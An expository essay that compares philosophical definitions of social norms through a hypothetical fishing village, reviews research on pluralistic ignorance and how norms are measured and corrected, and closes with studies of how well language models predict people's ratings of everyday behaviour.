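Bicchieri's later chapter with Sontuoso is less clear on this point. She and Sontuoso write that a group has a norm and follows it if the conditions hold and the members' beliefs are correct. The villagers don't meet the second requirement, because they falsely believe that most people approve of the owner's half. But Bicchieri and Sontuoso write "if", not "only if", so they have not ruled out norms that rest on mistakes.

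Guala (2017), in *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild*, compares three versions of Bicchieri's definition. The 1993 version required only that almost everyone prefers to conform if almost everyone else does, and believes that almost everyone else does. The villagers would not meet that definition, because 80 of them also want approval. The 2017 version requires people to believe that most of their reference network follows the rule and thinks people ought to follow it. Guala notes that this puts an "ought" in the definition, but only as part of what people believe.

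### The definition of Brennan and colleagues

The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood start from people's own attitudes. Gaus (2014), in *Explaining Norms*, a review of their book of the same name, quotes their definition. A principle is a norm within a group if and only if

1. a significant proportion of the group have normative attitudes that correspond to the principle, and
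2. a significant proportion of the group know this.

Normative attitudes include beliefs about what people ought to do, and reactions such as guilt and disapproval. A disposition to have such attitudes is enough. People don't have to follow the principle or even want to.

In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) explain why a norm requires people to know about each other's attitudes. Suppose most people in a society think masturbation is always wrong, but nobody knows that others think so, and films and magazines treat it as no big deal. They argue that it would be odd to say this society has a norm against it.

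To apply the definition to the village, we have to decide how many people make up "a significant proportion". Suppose for simplicity that every villager makes the average guess, which is that 65 people endorse the owner's half and 35 endorse equal shares.

If "a significant proportion" means a majority, the village has no norm about the catch. Only 30 people endorse the owner's half. Seventy endorse equal shares, but the villagers don't know that a majority do.

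If 30 people are a "significant proportion", the village has two conflicting norms. Thirty people endorse the owner's half, 70 endorse equal shares, and the villagers correctly believe that each rule has at least 30 supporters, though one might doubt that a true belief based on a wrong estimate is knowledge. If the threshold is between 31 and 35 people, the only norm is equal shares, which at most ten people practise. Southwood and Eriksson welcome the vagueness of "significant proportion" because whether a group has a norm is also vague. But in this village the threshold determines which norms the group has, as well as how clear a case it is.

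Private endorsement is also only one kind of normative attitude. Some of the 70 may think equal shares would be better but still blame a deckhand who takes more than the custom allows, because the rest of the crew were relying on the custom. If enough of them would do this, and the villagers know it, the owner's half could be a norm by this definition too. The majority verdict rests on the assumption that the reluctant followers would not blame anyone for breaking the rule.

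Like Southwood before them, Brennan and colleagues also separate social norms from moral ones by whether people's reasons include the group's own practice. The 70 villagers can't justify equal shares by saying that everyone here divides equally, because they can see that people don't. If equal shares is a norm in this village, it is probably a moral one.

### Lewis and Searle on the same village

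Lewis's conventions depend on what people do and prefer, while Searle's institutions depend on what people recognise, even grudgingly. The table compares what all four theories imply about the owner's half.

| Theory | Does the village have this rule as a norm, convention or institution? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bicchieri | Yes, and the villagers follow it | They know the rule, 70 or 80 people are enough, and people can gain by cheating |
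| Brennan and colleagues | No, if a significant proportion is a majority | The reluctant followers would not blame people who break the rule |
| Lewis | No by his strict definition, yes by looser ones | On the looser definitions, people expect others to follow the rule and do best to follow it too |
| Searle | Yes | Enough villagers treat half of the catch as the owner's by right |

Lewis's strict definition excludes the rule because owners and deckhands want different divisions. Even if the rule met a looser definition, that would show only that the village has a convention, not that it has a norm. Southwood and Eriksson imagine a group of friends who have a convention without a norm. The friends meet for lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday because they expect each other to come. They all hate feeling obliged to do things, and if anyone thought they had to come, they would stop enjoying it.

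Applying Searle's theory requires an assumption about what people think when they hand over the fish. The reluctant followers have given the owner a right to his half if they would call it stealing for a deckhand to take fish from it, but not if they think the owner is taking what isn't his and give in only to avoid a fight.

### What the villagers are right and wrong about

If expectations make the norm, the owner's half is in force even though 70 of the 100 villagers reject it. The villagers are then right to tell a newcomer that half goes to the owner, but wrong to believe that most of them think this is fair.

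If a norm exists only when a majority privately supports it, the villagers believe in a norm that doesn't exist, even though ninety of them follow it.

"What people believe about the norm" can mean what they believe the rule is or what they believe other people endorse. In this village, people believe that the rule is that the owner gets half, and that about 65 of the 100 favour it. By Bicchieri's definition, the first belief is true and the second is false. By the definition of Brennan and colleagues, with a majority threshold, both are false.

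How much of a norm consists of people's beliefs therefore depends on the definition. For Bicchieri, beliefs about other people's attitudes are part of the norm. An observer who knew what every villager expected, and on what conditions each would follow the rule, could work out that it was in force without knowing who privately liked it. But beliefs alone are not enough. If people in a second village had the same beliefs but didn't care what their neighbours thought, owners there would keep as many fish as they could get away with, and the village would have no social norm about the catch.

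For Brennan and colleagues, a norm depends mostly on what people privately think. Many people in the group must also know that others support the norm, and since nobody can know something false, they must be right about that support. When people misjudge each other's attitudes, they can be confident that a norm exists when it doesn't.

Suppose the village held a secret ballot and then announced that 70 people had voted for equal shares. By the definition of Brennan and colleagues, equal shares would become a norm as soon as enough people heard the result, even if no one had yet divided a catch that way. By Bicchieri's definition, the owner's half would probably lose most of its followers, because they would no longer expect approval. But the village would not follow a norm of equal shares until enough people also expected others to divide equally, so it might have no norm in force for a few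 days.

Guala objects to the way Bicchieri words her conditions. He argues that a sensible person's *choice* depends on beliefs about what others will do, but their *preference* should depend on what others actually do. In the village, a deckhand who wants to follow the rule only when his neighbours believe in it is not getting what he wants, because most of them don't. He follows it because he mistakenly thinks they do. Guala's wording would not change which rule the village follows, but it would show more clearly that many people follow it by mistake.

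### Norms that people break

Brennan and colleagues test rival definitions of a norm with a story about an imaginary Moldova, where everyone thinks it is wrong to urinate in public swimming pools. They know that others agree, they disapprove of people who do it, and they feel guilty when they do it themselves. But they all do it, and each wrongly thinks that the others don't. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a group can have a norm that everybody breaks.

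The story is less of a problem for Bicchieri than it may seem, since she also allows norms that nobody follows. The trouble comes from the conditional preference in her definition. The swimmers break the rule even though they think others follow it and expect them to follow it too. If this shows that they don't prefer to follow the rule even under those conditions, they have no social norm by her definition, but they may have one if they would prefer to follow it and are too lazy to get out of the water.

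In the earlier example of the widows' tenth, everyone accepts the rule, but most crews quietly keep the fish. If the villagers know that they agree, Brennan and colleagues would say that they have a norm. Bicchieri would need to know why the crews keep the fish. If each crew would hand over the tenth as long as it thought the others did too, the norm exists, but the crews won't follow it until they trust each other to do so. If they would keep the fish in any case, the villagers approve of giving widows the tenth but have no norm.

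Another objection is that some people follow a norm while secretly wishing they didn't have to. Brennan and colleagues conclude from such cases that a norm doesn't require a desire to follow it. But Bicchieri counts someone who obeys out of fear of punishment as preferring to obey under the circumstances. The objection works only if preferring to follow a rule requires liking the rule itself.

Southwood and Eriksson also argue that a conditional desire doesn't amount to accepting a rule. They imagine a woman who hides that she is a lesbian. She would love to come out if other lesbians did, but she doesn't think she or anyone else must. This is a good objection to Bicchieri's 1993 definition, which mentioned only what others do. It is weaker against the 2006 version, because the woman's wish doesn't depend on anyone thinking she ought to come out.

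Gaus thinks counterexamples of this kind count for little. Brennan and colleagues test definitions by asking whether people would call something a norm, but he argues that a definition can help explain behaviour even if it gets some odd cases wrong. He adds that experiments have supported surprising predictions from Bicchieri's model. This is a good reason to prefer her definition for predicting what will happen at the next landing, but a weaker reason to prefer it for describing the principles the villagers hold.

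Guala doubts that expectations explain most ordinary behaviour. Someone who sees a no-smoking sign in a waiting room usually just obeys it, without considering what the other people think. Bicchieri agrees that people often follow norms automatically. She calls her definition a "rational reconstruction" and treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that people may notice only when something goes wrong. For example, a skipper may count out the owner's half of the catch without thinking about anyone's opinion until another skipper divides a catch equally.

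### Norms that people follow unconditionally

Some people would divide a catch equally even if everyone else thought them fools for it. Gaus calls the rule they follow a personal norm. He complains that Brennan and colleagues leave out personal norms by requiring a significant proportion of a group to share the attitude. A lone deckhand who always refuses more than an equal share has a personal norm, but that doesn't make equal division a norm in the village.

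Bicchieri places most moral rules among these unconditional commitments but treats fairness rules as conditional. She writes that there is "nothing inherently good in our fairness norms" beyond their role in regulating how a society distributes things. Gaus cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who suggests that even equal division may be a personal norm for some people. They might favour an equal split while believing that others don't favour one and won't make one.

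Suppose 80 of the villagers were like this. They would divide every catch equally, and if they knew of each other's convictions, Brennan and colleagues would say they had a norm. By Bicchieri's definition, they would share a moral commitment but have no *social* norm. A newcomer who kept half would still be in trouble, so Bicchieri's definition would miss part of what governs the village's conduct. Bicchieri could reply that these villagers would keep dividing the catch equally even if they were told that their neighbours had changed their minds, whereas the same news could end a social norm.

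Brennan and colleagues' account has a different problem with moral norms. They hold that following a norm means doing what it requires because the norm requires it. But they also hold that people whose attitudes make up a moral norm don't base those attitudes on the group's having the norm. Gaus points out that these people therefore can't coherently follow that norm. A deckhand who would divide equally no matter what anyone else accepted is acting on his own conviction, so he can't also be doing it because the village has a norm.

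Gaus prefers the view that rules of justice can be both moral and conditional. For example, a just person may think that everyone ought to respect property, but only as long as enough others do. This view fits the earlier cases of queues and tips better than a definition under which no norm can be both social and moral.

### Norms as support that people show

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, reject both definitions. They argue that people make a norm by communicating support for it, much as they make a promise by giving their word. In the basic version of their account, a group has a norm if enough members have communicated to enough others that they want something to be obligatory. They can communicate this through words, nods or disapproving looks.

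Dietrich and Spiekermann's main example against attitude-based definitions is a group whose members each separately dream that all the others expect a certain behaviour. They wake up believing it, start to expect the behaviour themselves, and act accordingly. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the group has only the illusion of a norm until its members have communicated.

This contradicts the earlier suggestion that the villagers would have a new rule if they all woke up believing in it. But the disagreement would probably be brief. At the first landing, the owners would take half, the crews would nod, and someone would scold a deckhand who objected. By evening, the village would have a norm on Dietrich and Spiekermann's view too. Expectations alone would have been enough to predict what happened at the landing.

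On Dietrich and Spiekermann's view, by contrast, if the reluctant followers have publicly supported the owner's half, they have helped to make it a norm, even if they were pretending. Dietrich and Spiekermann also consider a stricter version that requires the support to be sincere. Only 30 of the 100 villagers could then count, which might not be enough. Another version requires people to believe the support they see, which the villagers do.

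The versions differ more clearly when a mafia boss orders everyone to paint their front door blue. People comply and pretend to approve, but nobody is fooled. This could count as a norm under the basic version but not under the two stricter ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the basic version by saying that frightened people would usually let some disapproval show.

### Reconciling Bicchieri with Kuran

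All of these comparisons assume that 30 villagers really endorse the owner's half and 70 really don't. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, question what such private attitudes are. They try to combine Bicchieri's theory with the economist Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification, his term for hiding one's real preferences to avoid trouble.

In Kuran's model, three things affect how well off a person is:

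- *Intrinsic utility* comes from the outcome itself, such as getting more fish under equal shares.
- *Reputational utility* comes from how others respond to what the person says.
- *Expressive utility* comes from saying what one really thinks.

One deckhand's opinion hardly changes which rule the village follows, so Kuran leaves intrinsic utility, what a person gains or loses from the rule itself, out of his explanation of what people say in public. The deckhand will praise the owner's half if the trouble he expects from criticising it outweighs the relief of being honest.

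Ross and Wang think Bicchieri's account of pluralistic ignorance doesn't distinguish people who falsify their preferences from people who are simply wrong about what is normal. Students who overestimate how much others drink may never have formed a view about whether students *ought* to drink heavily, and so may have no view to hide. But Bicchieri describes people who privately reject a norm they think others support, which suggests they are hiding their own view.

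To bring the theories together, Ross and Wang borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On his view, beliefs and preferences are things people attribute to themselves and others to make sense of behavior, not hidden objects in people's heads. A "private" preference is then usually one that a person expresses to some people but not to others. Someone who falsifies a preference expresses conflicting preferences in different reference networks.

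In the village, one deckhand may tell his wife every night that the owner's half is robbery, yet defend it on the beach. Another may never have thought about the split until a researcher asked him, and may then have said that equal shares sounded fair. A survey would count both among the 70, but only the first is falsifying his preference.

This makes Kuran's and Bicchieri's theories easier to combine. Kuran's theory explains why the first deckhand hides his view, and Bicchieri's explains how the resulting expectations keep the rule going. Ross and Wang describe how a combined model might work but leave formalizing it to later research. Their proposal also creates a problem for definitions based on private attitudes, since the number of villagers who endorse a rule may depend on who asks them and who else is listening.

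Ross and Wang are less convincing when they doubt that unconditional moral norms matter much. They argue that if someone announced a moral norm that nobody else endorsed, such as a ban on signing documents in green ink, people would think the person had misunderstood morality. But someone can hold a norm unconditionally and still share it with others. A villager may have learned from her parents that everyone who goes to sea deserves an equal share, and she may know many people who agree. She could still be ready to stand by it if they all changed their minds.

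## Pluralistic ignorance and misperceived norms

In the village of a hundred people, 70 want equal shares, but the average villager thinks that 65 endorse the owner's half. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a rule but think that most others support it. To find out whether a real village was like this, a researcher would have to measure separately what villagers privately endorse, what they think others endorse, and which norm is in force.

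### Two ways to measure a norm

Economists often study sharing with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, used this game to test whether dictators are influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they expect others to approve of. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, describe how Bicchieri and Xiao measured approval. Participants first said whether they thought the dictator should split the money about equally. They then guessed how many others had said yes, and the researchers paid them for a correct guess.

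The researcher can compare the opinions, which measure private endorsement, with the guesses, which measure how much endorsement people believe there is. In the village, 30 people would say the owner should get half, but the average guess would be 65.

This method depends on people giving their honest opinions, but it doesn't pay them for honesty. If the deckhands all tell the researcher what the owner wants to hear, a villager who expects this can win the prize by predicting their lies. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, tried to provoke such insincerity by varying the threat that outside monitors would punish people for their stated opinions. The effect was fairly small and not statistically significant, though they warn that it may be larger when people know they have a reason to lie. The wording of the question matters too. Charness and colleagues note that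 people asked what is "fair" may think of rewarding each person's contribution, even if they also know a norm of equal division.

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber asked 199 people to read about a dictator game and rate each possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end they picked one choice at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common rating in the session. Someone who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expected the others to condemn it, would do best to condemn it too.

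Some participants read about a dictator who started with $10 and could give some to a stranger. The rest read about a dictator and a stranger who started with $5 each, where the dictator could give or take money. In either version, the dictator could end up with $8 and the stranger with $2. Participants most often rated giving $2 in the first version "somewhat inappropriate" and taking $3 in the second "very inappropriate". The average ratings were −0.44 and −0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. People agreed that taking was worse than giving too little, even when the final split was the same.

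Matching hides pluralistic ignorance. If every villager expects the others to call the owner's half appropriate, they will all call it appropriate and collect their bonuses, and the researcher won't learn that 70 of them reject it. *When in Rome* distinguishes Bicchieri and Xiao's guesses, which reflect shared beliefs about personal opinions, from Krupka and Weber's ratings, which reflect shared beliefs about shared beliefs.

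Charness and colleagues say that, under pluralistic ignorance, people's guesses about each other's opinions would not reveal an accurate norm. That is true if a norm consists of what people privately think. On Bicchieri's definition, however, a researcher needs the mistaken figure of 65 to predict the next landing.

The matching task is also hard to understand. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) repeated Krupka and Weber's comparison with 751 people in the United States, divided among five versions of the rating task. About half of those given the original matching task misunderstood it at first. In all five versions, people rated taking as worse than giving too little, but the difference was smallest with matching and largest when people simply gave their own ratings. Those simple ratings also best predicted what dictators had done in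 the original experiment. However, they don't cleanly measure private endorsement, because people were still rating what is *socially* appropriate. Charness and colleagues describe another comparison in which the matching task predicted behaviour best.

| What the researcher does | What this measures | Result in the village | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks people for their own view | Private endorsement | 30 of 100 endorse the owner's half | People may lie |
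| Pays for correct guesses about those answers | Believed endorsement | The average guess is 65 | People may correctly guess other people's lies |
| Pays people for matching each other's ratings | What people expect others to call appropriate | Probably "half is appropriate" | People may misunderstand the task, and it conceals private dissent |
| Watches the landings | Conduct | 90 of 100 follow the rule | Conduct doesn't show why people follow it |

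The researcher also has to say whose ratings people should try to match. Charness and colleagues report that Democrats and Republicans used their own party's standards in the matching task only when the researchers reminded them of their party. A deckhand might likewise give one rating when thinking of the other crews and another when thinking of the merchants in town.

### Drinking, work and the climate

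In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance, in 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated themselves at about 5.3 on average and the average student at about 7. The two figures should have matched, so the students were overestimating how comfortable others were. Over the course of a term, men's own attitudes moved toward the norm they imagined, while women's did not. Students who felt out of step with the others also felt more alienated from the university, even though they had misjudged what most of the others thought.

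*Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, reports that a later study of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities found the same pattern, with students mostly drinking far less than their peers supposed. Their mistake was partly about conduct, whereas Prentice and Miller's students were wrong about each other's attitudes.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott questioned about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed, and the average guess was 63%. So the typical man knew he was in the majority but thought it was much smaller than it was.

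The largest study covers 125 countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses its answers from 129,902 people, usually about 1,000 in each country. Worldwide, 69% were willing to contribute 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people thought only 43% were. The average gap was 28.7 percentage points when each country counts equally, with a gap of about 44 points in Guinea and 12 in Thailand.

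The climate question is closer to a fairness norm than the drinking question because it is about sharing a burden. But it asks what people are willing to do, not what they think everyone ought to do. Taxes are a better example. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes a study by Michael Wenzel in which Australian taxpayers thought others cared less than they did about claiming deductions honestly. Someone who thinks everyone else is cheating may feel foolish for paying a full share.

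People sometimes suppose that others are more conservative or more selfish than themselves, but in the early 1970s, students at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, thought their peers were more liberal than they really were. A researcher therefore can't correct for misperception by assuming that it always runs in the same direction.

It also doesn't help to know that people tend to think others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the village, the 30 people who endorse the owner's half might guess on average that 79 people endorse it, while the other 70 might guess 59. Each side guesses that its own view has more support than the other side thinks it has. Yet both sides greatly overestimate support for the owner's half, and the average guess across the village is 65.

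### How people come to misjudge each other

The villagers can see how others divide fish but not what they think of the rule. Since 90 of them follow it, a villager would naturally suppose that most of them like it. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, report that people who learn that a behaviour is common tend to conclude that others approve of it. The reverse inference is weaker. People who hear that everyone approves of honesty don't necessarily conclude that everyone is honest.

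This inference goes wrong most easily when opinions have changed but behaviour hasn't. Daniel Katz, one of the first psychologists to study pluralistic ignorance, found that most members of white American college fraternities had no personal objection to admitting students of other races. They still voted to keep those students out because they thought the other members objected, and each vote gave the others more reason to believe that most members did object.

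The loudest people in a large group may not be typical of it. Miller describes studies of prisons in which both guards and inmates thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was. The most hostile members of each side tended to become its spokesmen. In a vegetarian dormitory, one very visible enthusiast for strict rules seems to have misled the residents about how strict the others wanted to be. If the skipper who talks most on the beach also most admires the owner's half, a newcomer may assume that the rest of the village shares his view.

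People also misread each other in small groups where everyone can see everyone else. After a confusing lecture, students often ask no questions because they are afraid of looking stupid, but assume that the others are quiet because they understood. They may also wrongly think that their own confusion shows on their faces. Similarly, a deckhand who frowns as he hands over the owner's half of the catch may think he has made his view plain, while the rest of the crew assumes he is concentrating on counting the fish.

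People sometimes go further and enforce a rule they dislike, which sociologists call false enforcement. In a 2009 study by the sociologists Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy, participants at a wine tasting who had gone along with a group's mistaken ratings then evaluated the one person who had disagreed. They judged this person more harshly in front of the group than in private. Similarly, a deckhand who secretly wants equal shares might scold a crewmate for demanding them, so that nobody suspects him of going along out of fear. The crewmate will then think he supports the owner's half.

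Because of this, people can't always correct their mistake by meeting more of their neighbours. If the villager who has talked to five pretenders talks to fifty, she will only become more confident in her mistake. Miller adds that a gap can also close if people come to believe what they have been pretending to believe, which makes the illusory majority real.

A gap can even arise when nobody pretends. Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, presents a mathematical model in which people are honest and reason correctly from what they know. Suppose that the members of a second village all start from the idea that the owner should get *μ* fish out of a hundred, because that is the old custom. Each villager also has some private experience, such as having seen what a boat costs to run, which suggests a different number, *y*. The villager's own opinion *r* is a weighted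 average of the two:

*r* = (1 − *w*)*μ* + *wy*

The weight *w*, which is between 0 and 1, is higher when people are less sure of the old idea and when their private experience is more reliable. To estimate the average opinion, the villager reasons that the others also started from *μ* and that their experience probably suggests something close to *r*. The estimate is therefore (1 − *w*)*μ* + *wr*.

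Let *μ* be 60 and *w* be ½, and suppose that boats have become cheaper, so that people's experience now suggests 40 on average. The average villager then thinks the owner should get (60 + 40)/2 = 50 fish, but estimates that the others favour (60 + 50)/2 = 55. Villagers have moved away from the old custom, but they underestimate how far the others have moved.

Lin assumes that there is a true standard of appropriate behaviour and that people's opinions are estimates of it. That assumption suits a question such as how much a boat costs to run, but it suits fairness less well if what counts as a fair share depends partly on what the villagers accept.

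### When a rule suddenly collapses

A rule that looks secure may be close to collapse if people are hiding their opinions. Kuran used this idea to explain why the Shah's government in Iran and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so quickly. In his account, speaking out brings less trouble as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before the relief of being honest outweighs the trouble.

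Suppose there are ten deckhands on the beach, and a deckhand who criticises the owner's half suffers trouble as bad as losing 10 − *n* fish, where *n* is the number of others already criticising it.

- Deckhand 1 hates the rule so much that he will speak out alone.
- For deckhands 2 and 3, honesty is worth 8.5 fish. They will speak out once two others have done so, because the trouble is then worth only 8 fish.
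- Deckhand 4 will speak out after three others, deckhand 5 after four, and so on up to deckhand 9, who needs eight.
- Deckhand 10 likes the rule and will never speak out against it.

Deckhand 1 complains every day, and nobody joins him. A visitor would conclude that the village has one malcontent.

Then deckhand 2 quarrels with his boat's owner, which slightly raises the value he places on honesty, to 9.5 fish. He now needs only one other critic to speak up, so he joins deckhand 1. Two critics are enough for deckhand 3, three are enough for deckhand 4, and so on until nine of the ten are demanding equal shares, even though only deckhand 2's feelings have changed.

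Neither the visitor nor the deckhands could easily have predicted this, because nobody could see the thresholds. If deckhand 3 had needed three critics instead of two, the protest would have stopped at two people, and the village would have kept its rule even though its opinions were almost the same.

Ross and Wang note that an election can start such a collapse, because people can vote honestly in secret and then all see the result at once. They contrast these collapses with the slow decline of heavy drinking among American students, which continued while many still overestimated how much others drank. Many of those students may have had no hidden opinion to reveal. So a researcher who finds a large gap between private and believed endorsement can't tell from the gap alone whether the norm will collapse, fade or last.

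### Could the gap be a mistake in measurement?

Perhaps surveys find misperceived norms simply because people are bad at guessing percentages and give answers near the middle when they are uncertain. Someone who has no idea how many others would give up 1% of their income may say "about half", and people who guess at random will also average about 50%.

This can be written as a formula:

average guess = 50 + *w*(true percentage − 50)

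If *w* is 1, people guess perfectly on average. If it is 0, they know nothing, and the formula gives a guess of 50%. The true figure in the climate survey was 69%, so any *w* from 0 to 1 gives a guess between 50% and 69%, not the 43% that people guessed. Noise could explain part of the gap, but something else must have pulled the guesses below 50%.

The Saudi result is more vulnerable, because the men's guesses, taken alone, would fit the theory that they knew a little and otherwise hedged toward the middle. With a true figure of 87%, the formula gives the observed guess of 63% if *w* is about 0.35. The Princeton students' answers don't fit that theory, because they placed themselves below the middle of their scale, which was 6, and the average student above it.

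A defender of the objection could say that people hedge toward some number other than 50. If they started by suspecting that only 20% of people would pay for the climate, and gave the truth a weight of 0.47, they would guess 43%. Lin's villagers also start from a number that need not be in the middle. But if people all over the world start from the idea that hardly anyone else would pay, they already misperceive each other, so the objection explains where the mistake comes from without showing that there is no mistake.

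Powdthavee and Geiger also found that the climate guesses were higher in countries where more people were willing to pay (coefficient 0.79, standard error 0.08), even after accounting for income, education and other differences between countries. People may know their compatriots well, or they may just assume that others are somewhat like themselves, only less generous.

The sample may also be biased, because people who care about the climate may be more willing to answer questions about it. The true figure would then be below 69%. If half of the people approached had refused to take part, the guess of 43% would be right about everyone only if just 17% of those who refused were willing to pay, since the average of 69 and 17 is 43. A bias that strong is hard to believe, though a weaker one could explain part of the gap.

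Insincere answers are the most serious worry. People can tell an interviewer that they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. If more than a third of those who said yes would not pay, the public's guess of 43% would be about right, and more accurate than the survey's own figure. The question about willingness cannot rule this out. Opinions about what people *ought* to do are less open to this objection, because someone can sincerely think that everyone should pay and still not pay.

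To check whether the men were answering sincerely, the researchers in the Saudi study used a technique that concealed each man's individual answer. They still found that a large majority supported women's right to work. Bursztyn and the economist David Yang later reviewed field studies of many kinds of beliefs about others and concluded that misperceptions are widespread and aren't due only to measurement error. The best evidence that the Saudi men had misjudged each other comes from what happened when they learned the truth.

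### What happens when people learn the truth

In the Saudi study, researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their session supported women working outside the home. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the true figure, 32% signed their wives up, compared with 23% of those who did not. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the other group. If the men's guesses about support had merely been careless, hearing the true figure should not have affected whether they signed their wives up.

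Miller describes other successes. Supporters of Prohibition in the United States tried to prevent opinion polls on it, and support collapsed after a poll showed how unpopular it was. In Wenzel's study, Australian taxpayers claimed fewer deductions after learning that others valued honesty more than they had thought. Perkins reported in *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002) that correcting students' beliefs had reduced problem drinking in several pilot studies and campus experiments.

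Later evidence on drinking was less encouraging. A 2015 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled dozens of student trials and concluded that any benefits were too small to matter much in practice. Powdthavee and Geiger likewise describe the evidence on correcting beliefs about the climate as mixed, though corrections tend to work best where the gap is large.

One reason for disappointing results is that people don't fully believe the correction. Miller reports that even successful corrections rarely move people's estimates all the way to the true figure. A student who sees drunk classmates every weekend has to choose between believing a poster and believing what he sees. Researchers had more success when students met to discuss drinking and heard each other's doubts directly, which also showed them why they had been wrong.

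People may also accept the correction but have other reasons not to act. In one experiment, researchers corrected students' beliefs about how often their peers took sexual risks. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither group reported talking more with their partners about safe sex. In another experiment, men learned that other men approved of standing up for women who faced sexism, but learning this wasn't enough to make them do it. A deckhand who learns that 70 of his neighbours agree with him may still dread an argument with any one of the other 30.

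A true announcement can make the misperception worse. If the village council announced that 90 of the 100 villagers follow the owner's half, it would strengthen the false belief that most of them approve. Bicchieri and Dimant warn that anti-corruption campaigns often make this mistake by telling people how common bribery is. They recommend announcing what the majority really thinks. But when Bicchieri and Xiao gave dictators conflicting information, their choices depended on what they expected other dictators to do, and what they thought others approved of had no significant effect. So announcing that 70 villagers favour equal shares might change little if every crew could see the others still handing over half.

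It also matters whether villagers know that the others have been told. Suppose the council sends each villager a confidential letter saying that 70 of the 100 want equal shares, and each thinks that nobody else has received one. Every villager now has a correct belief about what the others privately think, but supposes that the others are still mistaken and will keep handing over half and scolding anyone who doesn't. The norm of giving the owner half may therefore persist.

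If the council reads out the same figure on the beach, everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. A deckhand can now assume that his neighbours expect less support for the old rule, and a skipper who scolds him can no longer claim to speak for the village. On Bicchieri's account, the announcement therefore corrects people's beliefs and also weakens the norm itself.

Lin's model shows how public news can also change private opinions. In the second village, the average villager thought that the owner should get 50 fish and estimated that the others favoured 55. Suppose researchers question eight people from a neighbouring village with the same customs and experience, and find that their average opinion is also 50.

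If only one villager hears this, she reasons that these eight people also started from the old figure of 60, so their experience must have suggested 40. With eight more people's experience to go on, she lowers her own opinion from 50 to 42. Since nobody else has heard the news, the others' opinions stay the same, and she estimates that they favour 51, which is close to the truth and more accurate than her earlier belief.

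If everyone hears the news, they all reason in this way. The average opinion in the village falls by eight fish, from 50 to 42, and the average villager estimates that the others favour 42.2, so the gap almost disappears. If a researcher had correctly measured the average as 50 the day before and published it, the figure would have been wrong soon after people read it.

Lin also compares the effects of publishing the eight people's average opinion and publishing their average estimate of what others think. With the numbers used here, a rise of one fish in the average opinion would raise a single listener's estimate of the local norm by 0.8 fish, while the same rise in the average estimate would raise it by 1.6. The second effect is larger because people's estimates of others stay closer to the old custom than their own opinions do, so it takes a bigger change in their experience to move those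 estimates by one fish. Both effects more than double when everyone hears the news.

These results assume that listeners know how the researchers produced the figure and reason about it perfectly. Real villagers might take "50" at face value, and then their opinions would not fall to 42. Lin mentions experiments, including one with a message about fairness, in which it did matter whether people received a message privately or publicly, but the effects varied with the setting. The model also leaves out fear and pretence. In a village where people have been hiding their opinions, a public announcement could have a larger effect than Lin's calculation implies, because it might also push the first few deckhands past their thresholds.

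## What language models predict about norms and about beliefs

To describe the village of a hundred people correctly, an AI system would have to distinguish three facts about the owner's half. Thirty villagers privately endorse it, the average villager thinks 65 do, and the crews follow it at the landing. Researchers have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on all three kinds of question, but usually on only one kind at a time. A model can answer one kind well without being able to tell it from the others.

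### Average ratings of everyday behaviour

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict what Americans find appropriate. They used 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, each combining one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 settings. Each of 555 people had rated 50 scenarios from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate"). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

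GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in average ratings across scenarios. They were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 people's own ratings were. In a follow-up in August 2025, GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance and Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%.

The comparison with people favors the models, because the people weren't asked to guess the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus, but knows that most people do, would count as inaccurate for giving an honest opinion. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly estimating a shared standard, not reporting a personal taste. If so, the ratings mix what people themselves endorse with what they believe others endorse, and it is unclear which of these GPT-4.5 was predicting.

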